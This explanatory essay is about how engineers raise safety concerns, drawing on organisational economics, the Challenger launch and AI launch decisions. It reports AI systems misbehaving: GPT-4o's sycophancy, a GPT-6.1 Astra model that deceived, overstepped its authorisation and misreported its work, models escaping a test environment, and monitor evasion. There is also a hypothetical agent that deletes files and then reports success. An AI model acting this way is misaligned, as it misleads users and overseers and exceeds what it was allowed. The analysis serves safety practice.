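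After the crash, the engineers shortened the braking delay in stages, checking whether false alarms increased, and then removed it. Uber reported no increase. The engineers also worked with Volvo to stop the radars interfering with each other, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The software had improved by then and the cars were going more slowly, so the delay may have prevented more false alarms in 2017 than it would have a year later. Still, the engineers could have run the same staged test before the crash to learn how much the delay reduced safety and how many false alarms it prevented.

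### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained why in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A company has an interest in presenting such an episode as an honest mistake, but OpenAI did admit that it had released the update despite its own testers' doubts.

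Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model's personality, its general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. The results were good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

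OpenAI's update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

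User approval therefore helped to train the model and then to decide whether the training had worked. Flattery would tend to raise approval both times. A larger A/B test would not have revealed this problem, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version.

Some of the expert testers, experienced staff who try out each model by hand before a launch, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them.

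OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between positive test results and testers' subjective impressions. It chose to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The account does not name the person who made the decision, but that person gave the numbers more weight than the testers' doubts, even though the numbers could not have revealed the problem the testers had partly noticed.

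The launch finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It would also give more weight to testers' hands-on impressions. For an engineer with a half-formed worry, the most important change is OpenAI's promise to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only indirect measurements or impressions and the A/B tests look good. Before this, OpenAI had used its tests for deception mostly to track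 progress.

The promise sets no threshold for how many testers must be worried, and it gives none of them the right to stop a launch. Its effect depends on how the people who approve launches interpret it under a deadline.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September.

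Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and staying within the scope of the task. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

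These properties could conflict. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a website, and the site rejects the password. A lazy agent gives up at once. An overreaching agent logs in with a colleague's password it found in a shared folder, and a dishonest one then reports that the update went normally. Engineers who reward a model only for finishing tasks discourage laziness but may encourage overreach and dishonesty.

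The press accounts do not identify any employee who objected to the release. There may have been arguments inside the company, but the public case against the model rested on test results. OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision. Under its published policy, that would be the chief executive or someone the chief executive had chosen. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

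OpenAI was still releasing other models. It had added two to the GPT-6 range the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that the company did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. It also notes that most of the year's incidents with runaway agents happened during companies' own testing, so keeping a model from the public does not remove all the danger.

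### Why OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back

The public knows about Uber's braking delay and the GPT-4o update because they went wrong. Without a newspaper report, the public might never have heard about GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies presumably make many similar decisions that never become public, so these cases can suggest why a company stops but not how often it does.

One explanation is that by 2026 OpenAI was measuring the relevant safety properties. Uber, and OpenAI in 2025, had numbers for the benefits of going ahead but only e-mails or impressions as reasons to stop. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI, tests found the model less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. When the next version did badly on scope and honesty, OpenAI had these results to compare it with. The company had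 also promised in 2025 to let deception block a launch, and in 2026 it held back a model that its tests had found deceptive. This is what one would expect if OpenAI had kept its promise, but it does not prove that the promise caused the decision.

Measuring a danger is not enough, though. Miller gave Uber's executives figures, but the unit had no formal safety plan, let alone one that set an accident rate at which the cars had to stop. Similarly, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could, when told to, evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. The company said it took this seriously, but released the model. That may have been the right decision, since the model mostly did this under instruction. Still, the case shows that a worrying test result may only be written up in a safety report if no release criterion depends on it.

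Jain spoke of a "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI had such a criterion. It is unclear from the published statements what the bar was or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results. If OpenAI set it afterwards, it was a judgment about one model, and the company might hold the next model to a different bar.

Public pressure is the other obvious explanation. In July two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few days before the decision, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also accessed US government websites, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a review of its agents' internet use was still going on, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Altman had also just endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive for slower development.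 Releasing a new model known to overstep its permissions would have been hard to defend that month. Not all the pressure favored caution, since President Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails.

OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by holding the model back, since it already had a new flagship on the market and more models on the way, whereas the leaders of Uber's self-driving unit feared for the unit's survival. But this can't fully explain the decision, because the GPT-4o update was one of a series of routine improvements, and OpenAI could presumably have delayed it for a week without losing much either.

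The contrast between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that measurement matters. After the Hugging Face break-in, when it was already under scrutiny, OpenAI released the model that had improved at respecting limits and held back the one that fell short. If pressure alone had determined these decisions, it should have counted against both models. But pressure grew during September, with the call for a slowdown and the new disclosures, so the conditions for the two decisions were not quite the same.

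Both explanations are probably right. The tests showed which model had a problem, and the summer's incidents made that problem hard to ignore. OpenAI's process would face a more difficult challenge if a model narrowly failed the same tests in a year without such incidents, when a competitor was about to launch something better.

If measurement did matter, some of the engineers with the most influence over GPT-6.1 Astra were those who had built the tests for scope and honesty, perhaps months earlier and for a different model. They still needed someone with authority to agree that a bad result would count, but unlike the GPT-4o testers, they did not have to persuade an executive in the last week before a launch that something felt off.

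## Deciding what to fix alone and preparing a concern for management

Engineers can usually take several safety measures without asking anyone. For example, an engineer who suspects that a coding agent sometimes deletes files nobody asked it to touch can add a test that puts a decoy file next to the agent's working folder and checks that the file is still there after the agent runs. The engineer can also change the default in the team's own tools so that new agents can read files but not delete them. Colleagues can switch deletion back on, but many will never need to. The engineer can log every command the agent runs, so that someone can reconstruct an accident, and describe the suspected fault in the notes that other teams read before using the agent. If a colleague proposes a change that removes a permission check, the engineer can ask why in the code review, which may delay the change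 until somebody answers.

Most of these steps take no more than a few hours, which matters because product managers control much of an engineer's time. They are also easy to undo. But each has a limit. An engineer can add a test but usually can't require a release to pass it, and logging customers' conversations raises privacy questions that an engineer shouldn't settle alone.

### Why managers leave decisions to engineers

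Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why subordinates control many decisions that their bosses have the right to make. In their model, a boss and a subordinate can each put effort into studying a set of possible projects. The boss becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks whichever project the boss likes best. An uninformed boss approves what an informed subordinate proposes, because the proposal is worth having on average and a blind choice could be much worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability

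*(1 − E) × e*

Suppose a team lead has time to understand 30 per cent of the choices about how to test a model, and an engineer understands 80 per cent. The engineer decides the ones that only the engineer understands, which are 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent of the total. If the team lead takes on more staff and can follow only 10 per cent, the engineer's share rises to 72 per cent. Urgency has a similar effect, since a lead with little time makes only a quick check.

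The launch date is different, because executives have usually studied it and made up their minds. If E is 95 per cent, the same engineer decides only 4 per cent of the time. Engineers have the most influence over details that nobody senior has time to study.

In the model, close supervision also discourages subordinates from investigating. The more often the boss is informed (higher E) and overrules the subordinate, the less the subordinate gains from investigating, so the subordinate puts in less effort (lower e). If a team lead insists on choosing every test, engineers may look for fewer problems.

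Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the subordinate starts work without approval and the boss can stop it later, though stopping it causes some loss. The boss then intervenes only when letting the work continue would cause a large loss. Small safety fixes mostly work this way, and it helps that a manager who disagrees can easily undo them.

### When acting alone stops being legitimate

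The model describes who controls a decision and offers little guidance on who should, but it shows what can tempt subordinates to withhold information. Let β be the share of their best outcome that subordinates can expect when the boss chooses. Subordinates gain from helping the boss understand a decision only if β is greater than e. An engineer with β at 0.5 and e at 0.8 does better by withholding information from the team lead. Subordinates in the model are motivated by private benefit, but an engineer who feels sure of being right about safety has the same reason to withhold information.

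An engineer's real authority is legitimate if the manager would let the engineer keep it after learning how it was used. An engineer who picks the tests because the team lead is busy meets that standard. An engineer fails it by leaving a bad result out of a summary, knowing that the team lead would have acted on it, or by leaving out a reassuring result to delay a launch.

There is a case for deliberately doing objectionable work badly, but it leaves the employer with a false picture of its own software. If engineers fake work they dislike, nobody can rely on their safety tests either. One software engineer surveyed by Widder and colleagues had to build a system for getting past spam filters and deliberately built a poor one. Another turned down a contract, watched the company hire someone else, and felt it would have been ethically better to take the job and do it badly.

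An engineer also oversteps by making a change that creates work for other people without their agreement. For example, quietly switching an agent's monitor from loose to strict commits others to hundreds of extra hours of checking. It is within the engineer's job to measure what each setting misses and send the results to whoever chose the loose one.

Companies can make subordinates less tempted to hide information by formally giving them the right to make small decisions. In the model, subordinates with that right always gain from having a better-informed boss, because the boss can fill gaps in their knowledge but can't overrule them.

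### Which concerns get resolved

Anything larger needs someone's agreement, and Widder and colleagues collected accounts of how software engineers tried to get it. Their survey, which ran from May to August 2022, asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and left "ethical" undefined. They recruited participants through Twitter, programming forums, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup, and interviewed 21 of the 115 respondents. The respondents had been coding for 17 years on average. Their most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

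The researchers sorted the concerns by scope, from a single bug to the organisation's whole purpose.

| Scope | Concern | What the engineer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | A possible error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | Reported it | The company investigated and corrected a data entry error |
| Feature | Rounded GPS coordinates that could wrongly deny people flood insurance | Proposed a third answer, "maybe", for homes near the boundary | The client refused, and a manager threatened to fire the engineer |
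| Feature | An app that tracked employees through their own phones | Proposed switching tracking off outside the work site | The manager shared the worry but said the fix was too much work |
| Product | Telecoms software that the engineer suspected was used for surveillance | Put in less effort | The product was already in use, and the engineer felt powerless to change it |
| Purpose | A company whose business was payday lending | Saw no point in objecting | None |

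The crane report came after several high-profile crane accidents, when everyone was anxious to get the simulations right. The fix also gave the company what it already wanted. The two feature proposals were modest but still failed, one of them even though the manager agreed about the problem. A third engineer suggested that a virtual-reality product should offer different skin colours and work for people with one hand, and was told that nobody had asked for it. A narrow concern is easier to resolve, but somebody still has to think the fix is worth paying for.

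A machine-learning researcher had the clearest success in raising a concern larger than a bug. His project was meant to identify people in photographs, and he worried about bias and surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small for such a hard task, and the project switched to an easier one, checking whether two photographs show the same person. However, an argument about staffing stops working when the company hires more people.

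These stories come from volunteers and provide little evidence about leading AI companies. Most of the interviewees were building "smart" machines, but only one worked at a big technology company at the time, and he did not discuss any concerns there.

Still, the four scopes help engineers decide what to ask for. The engineer with the file-deleting agent could ask for a bug fix in how the agent reads folder names, a new feature that asks the customer before deleting anything, or a product that can't delete files. It makes sense to ask for the smallest change that would remove the danger. If the product would be safe only without the ability to delete files, asking for the bug fix wastes the engineer's one good chance to be heard.

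### Preparing the concern

A manager can agree that "the agent is unsafe" and then do nothing. Inaction is harder when the concern names a decision, the person who will make it and the date. If possible, the engineer should raise the concern well before that date, because a manager who is short of time tends to approve what is already planned, which in the last week before a launch is usually the launch itself.

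The engineer then needs to reproduce the fault. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other person can check immediately and without effort, from soft information, which they can treat only as a suggestion. The testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off had soft information. A script that makes the fault happen while the manager watches is much closer to hard information. Because AI models often respond differently to the same request, the engineer usually has to repeat the request many times and report how often the fault occurs, along with the exact version and settings. Trying to reproduce a fault sometimes reveals that it was in the test.

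The next step is to estimate how often the problem will happen in real use and how bad each case will be, then propose a fix and estimate how much work it would take. The engineer who wanted to limit employee tracking was turned down over the effort involved, and might have done better with an estimate of the hours and a second option that required less work. A concern is still worth raising without a fix, because the person who notices a danger may not know how to remove it.

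Finally, the engineer should say what evidence would change their mind. This gives the manager something specific to check and shows that the engineer isn't simply against the launch. If the engineer writes it down before the evidence arrives, it also protects against their own mistakes.

### A one-page memo

Suppose the coding agent carries out 2 million tasks a day. The engineer's memo might read as follows.

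> To the head of product: On 14 January you decide whether to release version 3.2 of the coding agent to all customers. This version sometimes deletes files outside the folder the customer named, then reports that the task succeeded. It did this in 3 of 60,000 test runs on a random sample of last month's customer tasks. When we repeated those three tasks 100 times each, it happened in 41 of the 300 runs. The script and logs are attached. At 2 million runs a day, a rate of 3 in 60,000 would mean about 100 failures a day, though with only three failures the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 290 (95% range). I recommend that the agent ask the customer before deleting anything outside the named folder. This would take two engineers three days, and customers would see about 5,000 extra questions a day. If there is no time before 14 January, version 3.2 could go out with deletion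 switched off. The fix could wait if customers can already restore these files in a minute or two, which the storage team can check by Friday.

The estimate of 100 is 3 ÷ 60,000 × 2,000,000. The range allows for luck. If the agent fails μ times on average in 60,000 runs, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing three or fewer is

*e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6)*

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. When μ is 8.77, that chance is only 2.5 per cent, so a higher average would make three failures surprisingly few. When μ is 0.62, the chance of seeing three or more is 2.5 per cent, so a lower average would make three surprisingly many. Multiplying both by 2,000,000 ÷ 60,000 gives about 21 and 292 failures a day.

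Including the range helps keep the manager from treating 100 as exact, even though a range this wide can look like a weakness. A clean result would have proved little, because even with no failures in the 60,000 runs, the same method would still have allowed for up to about 120 a day. Ten times as many runs with the same failure rate would narrow the range to roughly 70 to 140.

The range doesn't account for mistakes in how the engineer chose the tasks. The figure of 100 would probably be too high if the engineer had picked tasks because they involved deleting files, and too low if the sample left out the long, messy tasks on which agents tend to go wrong. The engineer therefore states in the memo where the tasks came from.

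The most important question is whether the recommendation would change within the range. Suppose a customer loses an hour to each wrongly deleted file and spends ten seconds on each extra question. The 5,000 questions take customers about 14 hours a day in total. The fix saves them 100 hours at 100 deletions a day and 20 hours at 20 deletions, assuming they read the question before they click yes. The fix is worth having across the whole range, so the engineer doesn't need to wait for more tests. If it had been worth having only above 50 deletions a day, the engineer should have asked for more test runs first.

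### Calling it a quality problem or a safety problem

The memo describes a quality problem (customers lose files) and a safety problem (an agent exceeded its permissions and gave a false report). Which problem should the engineer put first?

Management scholars call this kind of persuasion issue selling. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford argued that because senior managers can attend to only some of the issues competing for their time, the way people present an issue affects whether it gets attention. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes a 2001 study in which 42 mid-level managers at a non-profit hospital recalled their attempts to sell issues. They stressed how they had packaged an issue, when they had raised it and whom they had involved. But they were managers rather than engineers, and they may have been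 wrong about why they succeeded.

There is better evidence that employees are penalised for challenging a boss. Ethan Burris compared employees who try to change accepted practices with those who defend them, in three studies published in 2012 and summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Across 281 restaurants, the challengers tended to get worse performance ratings. This may only be because weaker employees complain more, but Burris also asked 45 business students and professionals to play the manager and read what an employee had said. They rated challengers as less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs, and were less likely to accept their ideas. The results were similar in 51 teams of undergraduates. A UT Austin report (2009) on an early version of this work concluded that employees' fear of repercussions is not just paranoia.

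A safety concern that would delay a launch challenges the team's plans, but the same concern sounds more like help when it is presented as a way to improve the product. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found this in interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had little authority over products, but they could get changes made by pointing to regulation or by treating ethics as part of quality assurance. This framing may also protect the engineer, since *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) suggests that people who advocate for ethics can sometimes carry on longer if their work is less visible.

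The penalty for challenging a boss also varies. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) reports a study of 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China and an experiment with 528 American adults. Leaders gave less power to employees who challenged them, unless those employees also helped the leader a great deal, for example with a heavy workload. The researchers measured how much power people received, not whether anyone acted on their concerns. Still, an engineer who has spent months fixing the team's tests probably risks less by being blunt than a newcomer does.

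Some research favours moral language. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) examined how employees persuade managers to act on social issues such as the environment or poverty. In surveys of 141 working adults and 88 pairs of employees and managers, moral arguments tied to the organisation's mission worked better than economic arguments or moral arguments alone. But the University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* (2019) reports that the economic argument was more persuasive when 170 adults imagined being a supervisor whose employee proposed a green technology. This experiment could isolate the effect of wording, but participants had nothing real at stake. The surveys involved real requests, though other factors may have explained why some succeeded.

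Nobody seems to have tested this properly in AI companies. Only two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. A reasonable guess is that safety language works better where the company has promised safety. At a company with a published safety framework, an engineer who says "the agent exceeds its permissions, which we said we would not allow" is appealing to the company's mission. At a start-up that has promised only speed, it may be better to start with the lost files.

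However, describing the fault only as a quality problem makes it look minor. One failure in 20,000 runs is a success rate of 99.995 per cent, which looks excellent next to a slow menu that annoys everybody. This description also narrows the fix. Asking users to confirm each deletion will save the files, but it will not show whether the agent also gives false reports about other work or oversteps its permissions when it sends emails. The engineer can avoid both problems by naming the danger in the first sentence and then explaining how it affects customers.

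Presenting a concern as a compliance or quality problem won't work when the concern has no business case. Ahlawat and colleagues call their result "minimum viable ethics" because arguments from compliance and quality left out ethical problems that were neither. GPT-4o's flattery would have been hard to present as a quality problem before the launch, since the users who tried the model liked it. Or suppose a chatbot helps a man find the new address of a former partner who is hiding from him. He is satisfied, she may never have used the product, and no quality score falls. Managers won't hear about the harm to her if engineers raise only what they can present as a quality problem.

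## What happens to a concern on its way up the management chain

A well-prepared concern can still fail. Take the memo about the coding agent that deletes customers' files. The engineer may lose their nerve and never send it. The team lead may reduce it to a line about "a rare file-handling bug" in a weekly update, so the head of product never learns that the agent also gave false reports. Or the head of product may read the whole memo and release the agent anyway.

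When a company ships an AI agent despite an engineer's safety memo, the engineer often can't tell whether a manager dropped the memo or an executive rejected it, because nobody explains the decision. Concerns are lost for different reasons at each level. Engineers stay silent because they expect speaking up to hurt them or achieve little. Managers filter concerns because of their own doubts and deadlines, and executives overrule them because they judge the danger or the value of the launch differently. A hotline might help when engineers stay silent or managers filter concerns, but not when an executive has already heard the warning and overruled it.

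### Concerns that nobody raises

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. One occasion was enough to count, so this does not mean that most concerns go unspoken. The most common reason for staying silent was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference.

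Olson, Fischer and colleagues' survey of 217 software practitioners, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), gives a better idea of how often people stay silent. Only the 123 who had seen ethical issues in their employer's software got questions about what they did next. Of those who answered, 25 per cent (30 of 121) said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem. Nineteen per cent said they rarely or never told more senior colleagues what they thought, and 27 per cent said that telling them rarely or never changed the product.

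Most of the respondents spoke up at least some of the time. Those who spoke up more often also tended to report more influence, with a correlation of 0.585. Speaking up may bring influence, or people may stop speaking up once they learn that nobody listens. The respondents came from a paid survey website and worked on all kinds of software, and about a third lived in Africa, so the percentages may be quite different at an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

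*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area. The survey asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could help someone spy on citizens. Seventy-four per cent said they would still build it, and 26 per cent said they would refuse or escalate. IT Brew, reporting the survey in February 2026, took this to mean that most engineers would "turn a blind eye".

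That may be too harsh, because one of the possible answers was to do the work "without significant objection", which suggests that some of the 74 per cent would object and then build the feature anyway. The sample was also not random, and people do not always do what they say they would in a survey. But over half of the developers also said that they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and regret comes too late for anyone to act on it.

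The reasons people go quiet are easier to see inside a team. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had four existing teams, 16 people in all, play a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. Three teams worked at large companies and the fourth was a group of activists. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game differed from real discussions.

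One company player felt comfortable because nothing said in the game would affect next month's pay. Another would not bring up worker exploitation with managers in the room. A woman who had heard that she was too negative at work now saved her disagreements for the things she felt most strongly about. She had no engineering background and said she doubted herself when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed to be wrong. But members of one team that played with their manager present said they could speak freely.

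Teams could also politely end a discussion by treating the concern as out of scope, without deciding whether it was right. One participant recalled someone raising the climate impact of large language models in a big meeting, where the others had instructions to use the models and did not want to hear about it. Teams were more willing to discuss problems that had a technical fix than to ask whether they should build the system at all.

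Fear of losing their jobs is one reason engineers keep quiet. A software founder told IT Brew that developers now worry about whether they could find another job, and that people earning seven figures will overlook a lot. But many of the reasons that Milliken and colleagues heard, and most of those from the card game, are about standing among colleagues. Engineers at leading AI companies may therefore keep quiet even when their skills are scarce and they have other job offers, because they don't want to be the person who always objects.

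### How managers filter concerns

The economist Oliver Williamson explained in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) why firms don't grow without limit. Suppose each subordinate carries out only 90 per cent of what their boss intends. After four steps down the hierarchy, 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of the original intention survives. Williamson called this control loss, and he thought information also gets distorted on its way up. He borrowed an illustration from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl gradually became a cat.

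A concern can change in the same way. An engineer writes that the agent deletes files outside its folder about 100 times a day and then reports success. The team lead tells the director that the agent has a rare file-handling bug, with a fix under way. The director tells the vice-president that there are a few known issues, none of them blocking the launch. Each may believe their own summary, but anyone whose manager is waiting for a launch has a reason to describe the problem more mildly.

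Other concerns don't arrive at all. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of deciding on projects. In a hierarchy, every evaluator in turn must approve a project, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how many projects are good and how bad each kind of mistake is.

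The same reasoning applies to safety concerns. Suppose a company's engineers raise 1,000 concerns in a year. In 50 of them, the danger is real and serious enough for a senior executive to act on. The other 950 are mistaken. Managers can partly tell the difference, so each one passes on a sound concern with probability 0.8 and a mistaken one with probability 0.3. With *n* layers of managers between the engineer and the executive, the number that arrive is

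*sound: 50 × 0.8ⁿ*

*mistaken: 950 × 0.3ⁿ*

| Layers | Sound concerns that arrive | Mistaken concerns that arrive | Share of arrivals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 285 | 12% |
| Two | 32 | about 86 | 27% |
| Four | about 20 | about 8 | 73% |

Although every manager in this example is fairly good at the job, 30 of the 50 sound concerns in the four-layer company never reach the executive. The executive has no way of noticing this, and the system seems to them to work very well because nearly three-quarters of the concerns that do arrive are sound.

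The filter is useful because, with only one layer, the executive would receive 325 concerns a year, seven out of eight of them mistaken, and might stop reading them. Going from four layers to two brings about 12 more sound concerns and 78 more mistaken ones, or about 6.5 mistaken ones for each sound one. If it takes half a day to find out that a concern is mistaken, finding each extra sound concern takes a little over three days. That is worth the time if the concern is that a model can break out of its test environment.

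Small changes in managers' behaviour add up over several layers. If a tight deadline lowers each manager's chance of passing on a sound concern from 80 to 70 per cent, the chance that it gets through four layers falls from 41 to 24 per cent. Filtering also encourages engineers to stay silent. Even without the deadline, if the executive acts on half of the concerns that arrive, an engineer with a sound concern has about one chance in five of changing anything, and may be much more likely to get a reputation for complaining.

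These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones in an AI company. The calculation also assumes that each manager judges independently. If everyone above the team lead trusts the team lead's verdict, four layers have the same effect as one, and 40 sound concerns and 285 mistaken ones get through.

### Adding a second channel

Suppose the engineer can also send the concern up a second route, such as the safety team's own management, which has four layers with the same probabilities. The executive now misses a sound concern only if both routes stop it, so the chance that it arrives is

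*1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)² ≈ 0.65*

With two four-layer routes, about 33 of the 50 sound concerns get through, slightly more than with a single two-layer route, but only about 15 mistaken ones do, instead of 86. Few mistaken concerns get through one four-layer route, so adding a second lets in few more.

This result assumes that managers on the two routes judge the concern independently. If they all ask the same head of product whether the problem is serious and follow the answer, the second route adds nothing. They may also share a launch date target, which would tend to make them reject the same concerns.

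Two routes can also tend to give the same result because some concerns are harder to demonstrate than others. Suppose half the sound concerns are easy to demonstrate and have a 0.95 chance of passing each manager, while the other half are hard to demonstrate and have a 0.65 chance. The average is still 0.8. One route delivers about 25 of the 50 sound concerns, and the second adds only about 7, compared with 12 in the original example. About 17 of the 25 concerns that are hard to demonstrate never arrive by either route. The GPT-4o testers' feeling that the model was slightly off was hard to demonstrate, and a second committee might well have found it as unconvincing as the first did.

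### The Challenger launch, January 1986

The best-documented case of engineers failing to stop a launch is that of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to fill a gap. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to go ahead. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, reconstructed what happened to their advice.

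Based on the forecast, the O-rings were expected to be at about 29°F (−2°C). On the coldest previous launch they had been at 53°F (12°C), and a lot of soot had blown past the seals. On a conference call with NASA, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, presented this as the company's recommendation.

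NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center objected strongly, and one said he was appalled. Thiokol's side asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnie Thompson, repeated their case against launching. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended the launch.

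Thiokol's managers heard the concern and overruled it. NASA's Marshall officials considered the question settled once Thiokol had changed its recommendation, and did not tell the senior officials who made the final launch decision that engineers had objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Boisjoly told the commission that the burden of proof had been reversed that evening. Normally a contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. When evidence is weak, this can settle the outcome. Suppose the evidence suggests a 20 per cent chance of disaster. That proves neither that the launch is safe nor that it will fail, so the shuttle stays on the ground under the normal rule but flies under the reversed one. The intern at the engagement-driven company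 in Ali and colleagues' study also faced the reversed rule, having to prove that harmful activity would cost more than limiting it.

The material the engineers sent NASA gave O-ring temperatures for only two past flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F (24°C). Gas had leaked past the seals on both, which suggested to a sceptic that temperature made no difference. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but displayed the evidence badly, and that one graph of damage against temperature for every flight would have made the danger obvious.

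The Rogers Commission later put the figures together. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had nothing to do with the damage, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

*7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003*

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could see where the damage lay before choosing where to divide the flights. It is still a stronger argument than the two flights that NASA's managers were looking at.

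Boisjoly rejected Tufte's criticism in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, a 2002 paper he wrote with the philosopher Wade Robison and others. They replied that the engineers did not have temperatures that night for all the earlier flights, and that Tufte had confused air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. The engineers' argument also depended less on the number of damaged flights than on the difference in severity between the leaks at 53°F and 75°F, the colder one being much worse. Boisjoly was defending his own work, but he has a point about the missing data. The practical lesson is to collect such figures months before anyone needs them, because an engineer cannot collect them during a conference call.

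Engineers and managers also disagreed widely about how dangerous the shuttle was in general. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA for the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight. The answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities, and management gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

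The shuttle's 24 successful flights were weak evidence for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, 24 successes were almost certain. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should therefore have ended up only about 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in every 68 flights.

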